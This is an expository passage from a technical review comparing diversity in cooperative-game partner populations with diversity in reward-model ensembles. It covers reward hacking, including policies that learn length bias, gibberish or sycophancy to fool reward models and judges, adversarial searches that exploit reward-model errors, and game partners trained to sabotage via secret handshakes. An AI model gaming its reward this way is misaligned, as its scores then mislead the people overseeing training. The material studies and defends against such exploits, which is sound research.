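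Researchers also still use the two methods to produce partners. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) trained 12 agents with each method and kept three copies of every agent. In Forced Coordination, an ordinary best response to such a population beat both of the more elaborate methods it was compared with.

A varied population helps only if the agent learns to respond differently to different partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* tested this in a game where one player signals a number from 1 to 4 using a private code. The other player can pass or guess the number, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong. As the pool of maximum-entropy partners grew, a single best response increasingly used one general strategy. An agent that first identified its partner's type and then chose a matching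 policy did better. In Overcooked, with partners made by varying the reward, a single best response kept improving as the pool grew from 5 to 75, but it improved less than the agent that chose among policies.

*PopGen* (2026) found a similar lack of adaptation in Overcooked, using test partners that did only part of the task. Some filled the pot but never served soup, and others served soup but never fetched an onion. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play or MEP kept to plating and serving, and did little when their partner was already doing those jobs. Their training pools contained partners of many skill levels, but probably few that were competent at one job and consistently left the other undone.

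## Partners trained to be incompatible

TrajeDi and the entropy bonus can both reward differences that don't matter to a teammate, such as two cooks taking different routes to the same pot. Partners trained from separate random seeds may hardly differ at all. Szot, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement*, trained pairs of simulated robots to do household jobs. Most partners that began from different random weights behaved alike, for instance by always reaching for the bowl when setting a table. An agent trained with them did not adapt to a partner that went for the fruit.

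Several research groups have therefore defined difference by its effect on results. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* explains the idea with two pairs that each play well and then swap a player. If the mixed pairs score as well as the original ones, the differences in behavior probably don't matter to a teammate, but if the mixed pairs fail, the original pairs follow different conventions.

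### From low scores to different partners

If two partners behave almost identically, any given agent will earn almost the same return with both. A large gap between the two returns therefore proves that the partners differ. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* (2023) states this as a formula. If an agent $\pi_A$ does much worse with partner $\pi_2$ than with partner $\pi_1$, so that

$$J(\pi_A,\pi_2) < (1-\varepsilon)\,J(\pi_A,\pi_1),$$

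then the distance between the two partners' policies is more than $\varepsilon$. The reverse does not hold, since the two cooks on different routes have different policies but work equally well with the same teammate. That makes the score a useful filter, because it ignores differences that have no effect on the result.

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, proved a similar result and built a training method on it, called LIPO. It trains a whole population at once, and each partner maximizes

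$$J(\pi_i,\pi_i) - \lambda\,J_{\text{XP}}(\pi_i).$$

The first term is the partner's self-play return. The second is its cross-play return with the rest of the population, and $\lambda$ sets the weight. Charakorn and colleagues also add a mutual-information term, which encourages small variations within each partner's way of playing.

In the lever game from the first section, nine levers are worth 1 point and a tenth is worth 0.9. If one partner has settled on the first lever, a second partner gets $1-\lambda$ under this objective for choosing the same lever and 1 for choosing any other full-value lever. Nine partners would therefore spread over the nine full-value levers, and a tenth partner would take the 0.9 lever if $\lambda$ is above 0.1.

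No single response works with all ten partners in a one-move game. Such a population is useful mainly in longer games, where the agent can infer its partner's convention from the first few moves and adapt.

### What incompatible partners find

*Diverse Conventions* tested the principle in a small game called Blind Bandits. Two players each go left or right several times without seeing the other's moves. One reward, S, requires only that the first player start with a left and the second end with a left. The other, G, requires one exact sequence of moves from both players. With three moves each, random play earns S in 1 of 4 games and G in 1 of 64, on average. There are 16 ways to earn S, so partners can act differently without ever discovering G.

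This happened with ADAP, which rewards different actions in the same situation. In ten runs, its two partners almost always both settled on S. When the researchers instead penalized the second partner for scoring well with the first, it consistently learned G. The penalty cancels the reward for every way of earning S, because all of them are compatible with the first partner, but it does not reduce the reward for G.

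Charakorn and colleagues report similar success in larger games with several possible goals, where LIPO consistently found more solutions than the methods they compared it with. One of these games is point-mass rendezvous, in which two agents score by meeting at a landmark. When agents are trained from separate seeds, chance determines which landmark they choose. *PopGen* describes five self-play populations of four agents, trained in a version with four landmarks. The populations covered 2.8 landmarks on average, close to the 2.7 or so that four random choices would cover, and in one population all four agents chose the same landmark.

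Charakorn and colleagues also used a version of Overcooked with several recipes. One run of LIPO produced eight partners with six different preferences. Two made tomato and carrot salad, and two chopped only lettuce. Of the other four, one preferred onions, one preferred tomato and lettuce salad, one preferred either lettuce or tomato, and one preferred any single ingredient. Agents trained with such populations were more robust. The preferences don't explain why partners that make the same dish would fail when paired with each other, though these partners may divide the work differently.

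Rahman (2023) developed the same idea at about the same time in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, which also measured diversity by the returns partners earn together. The resulting population improved an agent's performance with unfamiliar partners that played almost optimally. *n-LIPO* extends LIPO to larger teams, whose members must work well with one another and badly with members of other teams.

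But *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) criticizes these measures as heuristics and shows that maximizing them can miss some kinds of partner. In the ten-by-ten matrix game, for example, LIPO would tend to leave out one of the two compatible partners that let TrajeDi agents agree on column 1.

### Low scores from sabotage

*Diverse Conventions* also gives a reason for minimizing cross-play. Suppose that each future partner will play with whichever convention in a set $D$ suits it best. Adding a convention $\pi_n$ then raises the expected return by at least

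$$p(\pi_n)\left[J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \max_{\pi\in D} J(\pi_n,\pi)\right],$$

where $p(\pi_n)$ is the probability that a future partner plays $\pi_n$. The bracket is large when the new convention does well with itself and badly with every existing one. But nobody knows $p(\pi_n)$ during training, so the objective leaves it out. A partner can therefore raise the bracket by behaving in a way that no real teammate would.

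The simplest way for partners to be incompatible is to start with a secret handshake. In Overcooked, one cook might put a plate in a strange place at the start. If the other cook picks it up, they play normally; otherwise, the first cook stands still for the rest of the game. The handshake barely lowers self-play returns, because a copy of the same partner always completes it. Cross-play returns are very low, even though both partners may cook in exactly the same way after the handshake.

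Cui and colleagues measured this problem in Hanabi. They trained new agents to fail with an existing agent, which they call the repulser. In three-quarters of training games a new agent played with itself, and in the rest it played with the repulser and the score counted against it. This method is a simpler version of LIPO. The new agents scored almost 24 out of 25 with themselves and almost zero with their repulsers, which would suggest that they used a completely different convention from their repulsers.

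The new agents' moves suggest sabotage. Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card that hints had shown to be unplayable. The new agents did this 1.1 to 2.4 times per game with their repulsers and 1.6 times with other agents, while a normally trained agent did it about 0.06 times per game in self-play. A Hanabi team scores zero if it loses all three lives, and the new agents caused 2.67 of the three losses on average.

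### Giving the past another meaning

To prevent sabotage, training has to keep an agent from telling which partner it has. ADVERSITY, the method Cui and colleagues propose, relies on the fact that Hanabi players can't see their own cards. A history of hints and plays fits many possible hands, and the likely hands depend on what the partner meant by its moves.

At each turn of a training game, ADVERSITY interprets the history of play in one of two ways. With probability $\lambda$, it treats all the earlier moves as the repulser's, samples a hand consistent with that assumption, has the repulser respond to the agent's next move and reverses the sign of the reward. Otherwise, it samples a hand consistent with the agent's own side of the training, has a copy of the agent respond and leaves the reward unchanged.

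The agent sees the same history in both cases, so it can't sabotage one partner and cooperate with the other. It gains most from moves that its own copy understands and the repulser misreads. Training proceeds in levels to keep the agent from inventing arbitrary codes with its copy. At the first level, the agent interprets past moves as random, so a hint conveys only what it literally shows. At each later level, it interprets them using the level below. $\lambda$ falls from 0.25 to zero over seven levels.

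Agents trained by the two methods to fail with Rank Bot, which mostly gives hints about rank, earned very different scores with other partners:

| Partner | Simple cross-play penalty | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 23.7 | 24.3 |
| Rank Bot | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Color Bot, which prefers color hints | 1.1 | 19.8 |
| Clone Bot, which imitates people | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| OBL, trained to avoid private codes | 0.4 | 20.4 |

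The ADVERSITY agent learned to use color hints to point out playable cards, which Color Bot could follow but Rank Bot could not. The method is also more repeatable than the simple penalty. ADVERSITY agents trained separately against Rank Bot averaged 24.1 when paired with one another, compared with 0.6 for agents trained with the penalty.

ADVERSITY agents made fewer than 0.1 clearly bad plays per game, even with their repulsers. However, one agent trained to fail with OBL scored no more than 2.2 with any of the four bots. Low scores with everyone are therefore a reason to check an agent's moves, but they don't prove sabotage. ADVERSITY also takes a lot of computation, and it depends on hidden cards, because a game where players can see everything has no hidden state to reinterpret.

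### Switching to self-play without warning

*Diverse Conventions* proposes a remedy called mixed-play for fully visible games. At the start of a training game, the program randomly picks each player's moves from those of the new partner and an existing one. It then hands both sides to the new partner at a random moment, without any signal, for the rest of the game. Only the score from this second part counts, and the new partner is rewarded for raising it. A failed handshake is no longer a reason to stop cooperating, because the game may be about to become ordinary self-play.

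The full method, CoMeDi, adds one partner at a time. Each new partner maximizes

$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \alpha\,J(\pi_n,\pi^*) + \beta\,J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the existing partner with which it scores best and $J_M$ is the mixed-play return.

The researchers tried several values of $\beta$ in Balance Beam, a two-player game on a line of five positions. Both players must move on each of two turns, and they score best by landing on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The first partner the researchers trained worked well with a programmed player that broke ties by going right (1.37 points) but badly with one that went left (0.38). The researchers hoped the second partner would work well with the player that went left.

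| Weight of mixed-play, β | Self-play | Cross-play with first partner | Cross-play games ending with a step off the line | Score with left-going player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 1.13 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 1.23 |

The partners with the lowest cross-play score also had the worst self-play score, and they stepped off the line. The best convention, at $\beta = 0.5$, had a somewhat higher cross-play score. At $\beta = 1$, mixed-play had too strong an effect, and the second partner played perfectly with the first in 24% of cross-play games.

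The researchers then trained Overcooked agents with populations of eight partners and had 25 people play with the agents. In Coordination Ring, the kitchen with a circular path, the CoMeDi agent averaged 3.68 points. The agent whose partners had trained without mixed-play averaged 2.48, the ADAP agent 2.24 and the self-play agent 2.08. An expert human partner averaged 3.25. Part of CoMeDi's lead may come from skill, since its agent served 5.4 dishes per game when paired with a copy of itself, while the other agents served 1.9 to 3.5.

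CoMeDi's eight conventions were not equally useful. The researchers trained a classifier to match situations from the games with people to the conventions. Of the situations it matched fairly confidently, half fitted the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. Two others accounted for another 40%, and three hardly appeared. Training for incompatibility therefore produced some conventions that people used and some that they hardly used, as expected from an objective that leaves out $p(\pi_n)$.

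### Partners that differ in meaning

*PopGen* (October 2026) instead uses a language model to describe partners before any of them play. The model reads about a game and writes descriptions of different players, such as a cook who specializes in putting onions in the pot. It writes twice as many descriptions as the population requires and estimates each one's probability, which encourages less typical suggestions. It then merges them into the best set of the required size.

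A language model then turns each description into a program that controls a partner. After some trial games, another model uses screenshots and game records to judge whether the partner plays as described. If not, an advisor model diagnoses the problem, and the first model rewrites the program. It gets up to five attempts.

To measure diversity, the researchers convert each description into a vector $e_k$ of length 1 that represents its meaning. The distance between two descriptions is

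$$\sqrt{2\,(1-e_k^\top e_\ell)},$$

which is 0 for identical vectors and about 1.41 for unrelated ones. The population's diversity is the average over all pairs. A language model also rates each description for realism, relevance and specificity, for a total quality score of up to 15. Without some such check, nonsense could score highly for diversity.

| How the model wrote 30 descriptions | Diversity | Quality |
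|---|---|---|
| Each one independently | 0.446 | 14.45 |
| Several at a time, with probabilities | 0.726 | 12.03 |
| *PopGen*: extra descriptions, then selection | 0.728 | 12.74 |

Descriptions written independently had the highest quality but were also the most alike. Selecting from a larger set recovered some of the lost quality without reducing diversity. *PopGen* had 30% more diversity and 6% less quality than SemDiv, an earlier method that writes each new description after reading the previous ones.

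These figures describe texts, and a partner may not play the way its text describes. In new starting positions, the programs followed their descriptions in about 66% of games. Partners trained on reward functions that the language model wrote from the same descriptions did so in 43%. Agents trained with the programs also earned more in all four games tested, so it helps if partners reliably behave in the ways that are meant to make them different.

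### Larger populations, up to a point

The researchers varied the number of distinct training partners in Overcooked from one to eight while keeping the total amount of training fixed. They generated five populations of each size. Diversity rose from zero with one partner to 0.51 with four and then leveled off. With one or two partners, every agent scored about zero with at least one of the four test partners. With three or more, the average score with the most difficult test partner was much higher, reaching 39 at best. Adding the fourth partner raised the average score over all test partners by 34%, and adding more raised it little further.

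With four training partners, *PopGen* had the highest average score in all four games, ahead of self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, maximum-entropy training and CoMeDi. Its lead over CoMeDi in Overcooked was uncertain, at 121 points against 86, and depended on one test partner:

| Test partner | *PopGen* | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Only loads the pot | 36 | 11 |
| Loads and starts the pot | 341 | 81 |
| Only fetches dishes and serves | 53 | 141 |
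| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 | 112 |

Without the second partner, CoMeDi would average 88 points against 47 for *PopGen*. CoMeDi's agent mostly loaded onions, which suited the two partners that served. The *PopGen* agent more readily switched to the job its partner wasn't doing, whether loading the pot or serving. The two agents also learned from their populations in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training partners. The test partners were all programs, like *PopGen*'s training partners, and the researchers have not yet tested the method with people.

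### Competent partners with different needs

Training for diversity doesn't always make partners less skilled. ADVERSITY's agents averaged about 24 points in Hanabi self-play, about the same as the best of their repulsers, because Hanabi has many strong conventions. In the lever game, by contrast, the tenth partner has to accept 0.9 points to be different. Cui and colleagues note that skill can drop because of the game itself or because it is difficult to train for return and diversity at once.

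The Overcooked populations in *Diverse Conventions* suggest that the training method matters too. In Coordination Ring, the partners' average rewards ranged from 0 to 5.0 with ADAP, from 2.8 to 4.6 with the cross-play penalty alone, and from 4.9 to 6.0 with CoMeDi, whose weakest partner scored about as well as ADAP's best.

A partner can be competent without being able to do the whole job. A cook who only loads the pot never serves soup, but does well with a teammate who serves it. *Learning to Coordinate with Anyone* uses a similar standard, generating partners that do badly with the agent trained so far but can cooperate with a suitable teammate.

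A good self-play score isn't enough to show that a partner is competent, because a saboteur also does well with its own copy. Mixed-play also requires a partner to keep cooperating after an unfamiliar start. The most useful partners meet both requirements and differ in what they need the other player to do.

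## Evaluators trained to disagree

Some training methods for cooperative games reward partners for doing badly when paired with one another. Most reward-model ensembles have no such objective, so their members differ only by chance or because different developers made them. Models from different developers can still be too similar to prevent shared errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, accuracy fell while the combined score from four evaluators kept rising, even though each evaluator came from a different developer. One of the evaluators was the policy itself. Several methods make evaluators differ on purpose by changing their weights, their predictions or the examples they learn from.

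### Pushing adapters apart

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, trained five reward models as LoRA adapters on one shared language model. Member $n$'s adapter is a small update to the fixed weights $W$:

$$W_n = W + B_nA_n.$$

The rows of $A_n$ determine which directions in the network's internal representation the adapter uses, and $B_n$ turns the result into a change in the layer's output. Adapters that differed only in their random starting values estimated uncertainty poorly, which Zhai and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity.

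Their remedy is to stack the matrices $A_1, \dots, A_N$ into one tall matrix $A$ and reward it for having many independent rows. If each member has $r$ rows and all members are identical, the stack has at most $r$ independent rows. If no row is a combination of the others, it has $Nr$. This number, the rank, is hard to optimize directly, so they use the nuclear norm $\|A\|_*$, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. For one adapted layer, training maximizes

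$$\sum \log \sigma\big(\bar r(x,y_w) - \bar r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda\,\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F}.$$

The first term fits the ensemble's mean score $\bar r$ to the preference pairs. The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$, the square root of the sum of $A$'s squared entries, prevents larger weights alone from raising the second term.

Suppose two members have one row each. If both rows are $(1, 0)$, the singular values are 1.41 and 0, and the ratio of the two norms is 1. If the rows are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, both singular values are 1 and the ratio rises to 1.41. The term therefore favors adapters whose rows are perpendicular.

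The table shows accuracy on held-out comparisons and calibration error, the average gap between a reward model's confidence and how often it is right.

| Base model and task | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, TL;DR | Single model, fully fine-tuned | 0.694 | 0.485 |
| | Five adapters | 0.697 | 0.480 |
| | Five adapters with diversity term | 0.697 | 0.481 |
| Llama 2 7B, Helpfulness | Single model, fully fine-tuned | 0.685 | 0.515 |
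| | Five adapters | 0.710 | 0.496 |
| | Five adapters with diversity term | 0.720 | 0.485 |

Most of the gain came from the ensemble itself. The diversity term added one percentage point of accuracy with the larger model and nothing with the smaller one.

The diversity term had a clearer effect on disagreement during policy training. With ordinary adapters, disagreement rose steeply until the policy reached a KL divergence of about 50, which made good answers hard to distinguish from those of an overoptimized policy. Disagreement rose gradually as training went on when the term was included.

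A policy trained on the diverse ensemble's mean score still exploited it significantly. The exploitation disappeared when Zhai and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation of the members' scores from the mean. The complete method beat a single reward model on both tasks, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the diversity term and how much from the penalty.

### Different weights, same errors

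Ensemble members with very different weights can still make the same errors. A language model may represent length in several ways, for example with one direction for the number of words and another for the number of sentences. If one adapter reads the first direction and another reads the second, their rows can be perpendicular while both members reward long answers.

The adapters' rows are also nearly perpendicular before training begins. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 2 7B, typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, where 0 means perpendicular. The diversity term may therefore do little more than preserve differences that the random starting values created.

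Another weakness is that only the ensemble's mean score has to fit the preferences. One member can add a bonus for lists while another subtracts the same bonus, leaving the mean unchanged. The two then disagree strongly about lists, where the ensemble makes no error, but may still share a mistaken bonus for length.

This objective doesn't depend on how the members score new answers, so it does nothing to stop them from all learning the same error when that error is the easiest thing to learn. The same is true of a baseline in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), which trains several output layers on one fixed model and uses an extra frozen network to keep them different.

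### Same labels, different predictions

Two methods from 2022 compare predictions directly to address a common problem in image classification. If every cow in the labeled photos stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can fit the labels by recognizing either the animal or the background. Neural networks tend to learn the simpler feature, so every member of an ordinary ensemble may learn the background.

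Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head learns the labels. On a separate set of unlabeled images, their method, DivDis, also minimizes the mutual information between the predictions $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ of every pair of heads:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

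This is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's. An optional term keeps each head from giving every unlabeled image the same label.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models one after another. The first model trains as usual. The second has to fit the same labels, but it pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabeled examples. With two classes, the penalty on each example is

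$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big),$$

where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first model gives to class 0. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models choose different classes. Pagliardini and colleagues call this method D-BAT.

Both methods can find a feature that ordinary training misses. Lee and colleagues used bird photos in which every labeled water bird appeared over water and every labeled land bird over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. Two independently trained models reached 34.8%. Using extra labels to pick the better of the two raised this to only 36.0%, because neither had learned to recognize the birds reliably. Two DivDis heads reached 82.4%.

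Pagliardini and colleagues built image sets with an easy feature and a harder one that coincided in the labeled data. The table shows accuracy when only the harder feature predicted the class.

| Easy feature | Harder feature | Ordinary model | Better of two D-BAT models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color of a digit | Shape of the digit | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| Digit | Item of clothing beside it | 52.9 | 94.8 |
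| Digit | Vehicle beside it | 50.0 | 73.3 |

In these tests, the unlabeled images came from the same source as the test images. When the unlabeled set contained frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks, accuracy on vehicles fell from 73.3% to 58.0%.

### When length and helpfulness coincide

The same idea can be applied to a reward model that chooses between answers A and B. Suppose that in every labeled pair the longer answer is also the more helpful one, and that annotators always chose it. A model that follows length and a model that follows helpfulness both fit the labels perfectly. Length is easier to compute, so ordinary training would probably teach it to every member of an ensemble. Unlabeled pairs can separate the two rules:

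| Pair | Longer | More helpful | Length model chooses | Helpfulness model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled | A | A | A | A |
| Labeled | B | B | B | B |
| Unlabeled | A | B | A | B |
| Unlabeled | B | A | B | A |

Suppose the first model prefers the longer response and gives its choices a probability of 90%. A second model that prefers the longer response with the same confidence would differ from the first on an unlabeled pair 18% of the time, which gives a D-BAT penalty of $-\log 0.18 = 1.71$. A second model that prefers the more helpful response would differ 82% of the time, for a penalty of 0.20. Both candidates fit the labels, so D-BAT favors the one that prefers helpfulness. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a similar result for any two yes-or-no features that coincide in the labeled data and appear in other combinations in the unlabeled data.

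The labeled pairs don't show which of the two models is right. If people wanted the longest answer, the pairs would look the same and training would produce the same two models. To find out, someone has to label a pair on which the models disagree. If the annotator prefers the short, helpful answer, the second model is the one to use.

With perfectly reliable annotators, one such label is enough. If each label is wrong 25% of the time, the chance of selecting the wrong model is 25% with one label, 10% with the majority of five, and 2% with the majority of 15. DivDis requests labels for the examples on which its heads disagree most. With four labels, it outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. But the new labels must come from people who don't share the error, since annotators who favor long answers would select the length model.

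Averaging the two models' scores would only halve the reward for length. Using the lower score would protect better against this bias, but would also penalize short, helpful answers.

### The choice of unlabeled data

Both methods need unlabeled data in which the two features favor different responses, but they work best with different proportions of it. The table extends the example by giving the penalty on a second model that copies the length rule and on one that follows helpfulness, when both models assign 90% probability to their choices.

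| Unlabeled pairs in which the longer answer is more helpful | D-BAT: length | D-BAT: helpfulness | DivDis: length | DivDis: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.71 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 1.71 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 100% | 1.71 | 1.71 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

When length and helpfulness never coincide in the unlabeled data, D-BAT clearly favors a model that learns helpfulness over one that copies the length rule. DivDis favors neither, because a model that always makes the opposite choice is as predictable from the length rule as a copy is. When the features coincide half the time, DivDis favors helpfulness because the two models' choices are independent. D-BAT still favors helpfulness over a copy of the length rule, but it would favor a model that contradicts length on every unlabeled pair even more. If the features always coincide, neither method can separate them.

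Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, found the same pattern with images. D-BAT did best when the features were opposed, and DivDis did best when they were unrelated. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points with other mixtures. Using the second-best combination of network design and pretraining instead of the best also lowered accuracy, by up to 20 points.

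Ensemble members trained to disagree therefore still tend to learn features that their base model makes easy to learn. If length is the easiest feature for a reward model, the second easiest may be another error, such as a preference for lists. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement beyond two members, although a large enough ensemble might be expected to include one that learns to reward helpfulness.

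Pagliardini and colleagues describe another failure, which can occur when labeled and unlabeled examples are easy to tell apart. The second model can learn to distinguish them, then follow the first model's rule on labeled examples and reverse it on unlabeled ones, much as a game partner can use a secret handshake to decide when to cooperate.

### From image labels to human preferences

No one seems to have published a test of reward models trained this way to disagree about a policy's answers. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) covers the second half of the procedure. Its method treats the members of an ensemble as valid interpretations of the same data, and uses a few labeled examples from a new task to give more weight to the members that fit those examples best. The method doesn't retrain the members, so it can't help if all of them reward length.

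Human preferences are also a harder case than the bird photos because length and helpfulness only partly coincide. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally helpful answers 60% of the time. A reward model that learns this tendency has an average loss of 0.673 on such pairs, compared with 0.693 for one that ignores length. Training on these labels therefore pushes every ensemble member toward favoring length. A strong enough penalty on agreement could outweigh this small difference in loss, but we still couldn't tell from the data whether the second member had dropped an error or a real preference.

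DivDis had mixed results when the misleading feature was not perfectly correlated with the labels. Its worst-group accuracy on the standard bird photos was 85.6%, close to the best competing method's 86.7%. On a set of celebrity portraits, it was 55.0%, compared with 81.1%. In both comparisons, every method's settings were tuned on worst-group accuracy.

The unlabeled answers would also need to be chosen carefully. Answers from a partly trained policy are a natural choice because they show what the policy has begun to exploit. But if that policy always writes long answers, two of its answers to the same prompt will hardly differ in length. Pairing one of its answers with one from the original policy would better separate length from helpfulness, but would also make it easier for an ensemble member to recognize which policy wrote each answer and reverse its rule.

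### Searching for answers that fool one reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use disagreement to find errors and then train the reward model to avoid them. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write answers that a target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and a second reward model $R_2$ scores low. This adversarial policy maximizes

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y), \qquad \text{while keeping } R_1(x,y) > T(x).$$

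$T(x)$ is the target's average score for the original policy's answers to the prompt. The researchers tried $\lambda$ values of 8, 10 and 12, so a low score from the second model counts heavily.

They keep only answers with an unusually large gap between the two models' scores. Each becomes the rejected answer in a new preference pair, and an above-average answer from the original policy becomes the preferred one, so the new pairs need no human labels. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original data, retrain the reward model from scratch and repeat the search. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeds.

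The search was very effective against three leading open reward models. An attack counted as successful if the target model scored the adversarial answer higher than an answer that human annotators preferred. The comparison method trained a policy against the target model for too long.

| Target | Success of overlong training | Success of Adv-RM | Example of what the target rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
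| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 20% | 100% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 24% | 83% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 18% | 79% | Leaving out punctuation |

A language-model judge sometimes missed these failures. For attacks on the Llama-based target, the success rate was 71% with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge but 24% with a 405-billion-parameter Llama. Bukharin and colleagues warn that answers that fool the target may also fool the judge. The Llama judge's low figure fits that explanation because it belongs to the same model family as the target, though it confirmed most attacks on the other two targets.

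The researchers then trained policies against reward models produced this way. With human preference data, the policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. Training was also more stable than with the mean of an ensemble or the mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. With a synthetic true reward, peak policy quality rose only slightly, and the main benefit was that quality fell less afterwards. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

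### Errors that the search avoids

Adv-RM looks for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it steers away from errors they share. Invented scores, measured relative to an ordinary answer, show how strong this effect is when $\lambda = 10$:

| Answer | Target's score | Second model's score | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far too long | 3 | 3 | −27 |
| Contains gibberish | 1 | −2 | 21 |

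The adversary learns to write gibberish, even though the target overrates the long answer more. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss an answer that all the reward models overrate, so the search's failure after two rounds doesn't rule out shared exploits. Attacks on one open model rarely worked on another, which isn't surprising because the search favors errors peculiar to the target.

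Retraining might still reduce some errors that the search never finds. All the rejected answers are unusual, so the new reward model may learn to score unusual answers lower. In the synthetic test, policies trained on the new reward models showed little of the usual growth in answer length, even though favoring long answers is a typical shared error. But adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in those pairs.

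The choice of second model affects which errors the adversary can find. In the synthetic test, the two reward models differed only in random seed. The researchers paired the Gemma-based Skywork model with the Llama-based Nemotron model as the second evaluator, so the adversary could also find errors common to Gemma models, as long as Nemotron did not make them. A second model trained to disagree about length would, in principle, let the search find answers that are too long.

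### Correcting an error that every member makes

Other methods don't require a second reward model to reject the bad answer. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one policy, the Hacker, to exploit a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, learns to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal representations. An Auditor trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, though it wasn't directly rewarded for that.

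*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training for reward models. Policies trained on the resulting models stayed closer to their starting point than policies trained on the original reward model, and a language-model judge significantly preferred their answers. The judge may have missed errors that it shared with the reward models.

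If developers already know about an error, they can remove it directly. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a test with 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a matched answer that exploits a known weakness. The pairs cover 13 kinds of exploit, and the test revealed severe failures in some categories across eight reward models. A reward model's output layer multiplies the network's representation of an answer by a vector $w$ to produce the score. From a small set of such pairs, *HARVE* estimates the directions in the representation that go with exploitation, and then removes the part of $w$ that lies along them:

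$$w' = w - UU^\top w.$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. If the first coordinate tracks helpfulness, the second tracks length and $w = (2, 1)$, removing the length direction leaves $(2, 0)$. Applying such an edit to every member of an ensemble could remove a bonus for length even if the members had never disagreed about it. The edit made all eight models harder to exploit on average while preserving their general ability. However, someone must first recognize the exploit and supply the pairs.

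Reward models can also be updated repeatedly as the policy changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that if the reward model and policy adapt too closely to each other without an outside standard, they can settle on the same shortcuts.

Liu and colleagues' worst-case method can restrain a policy even when every reward model favors length, and it needs no examples of exploitation. But it penalizes real improvements that move the policy far from its starting point, because it has no information about which changes people would want.

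## How evaluator diversity differs from partner diversity

Partner populations and evaluator ensembles both need members that differ in the traits the learner might exploit. But unlike a partner, an evaluator also determines what counts as success, so some lessons from cooperative games don't apply to evaluators.

### A partner doesn't set the payoff

In Overcooked, a delivered soup earns the same reward whichever partner helped make it. A strange partner may make the work harder by blocking the way or forgetting the dishes, but it can't earn the team a reward for undelivered soup.

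A policy can earn this kind of reward from an evaluator's mistake. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language-model judge applies to each answer. The judge's biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, become part of the reward, so the policy gains as much from a point earned through bias as from one earned through quality.

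Incompetent partners can be useful, unlike incompetent evaluators. Including partly trained partners improved Fictitious Co-Play, probably because the agent had to learn the tasks its partner left undone. An untrained reward model, by contrast, gives arbitrary scores, and the policy learns to maximize them. If one of five reward models adds a point for every exclamation mark, the policy gains 0.2 points in the ensemble's mean score for each one.

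An agent can learn several skills from partners with incompatible habits, because it can watch each partner for a few moves and adapt. But a policy submits the same answer to every evaluator, so it has to compromise if one evaluator scores short answers higher and another scores long ones higher.

### Agreement can hide an error

The game's own reward measures how well separately trained agents work together, so a low cross-play score shows that they have learned private conventions. If all the training runs reach the same good convention, their agents have solved the coordination problem, at least among themselves.

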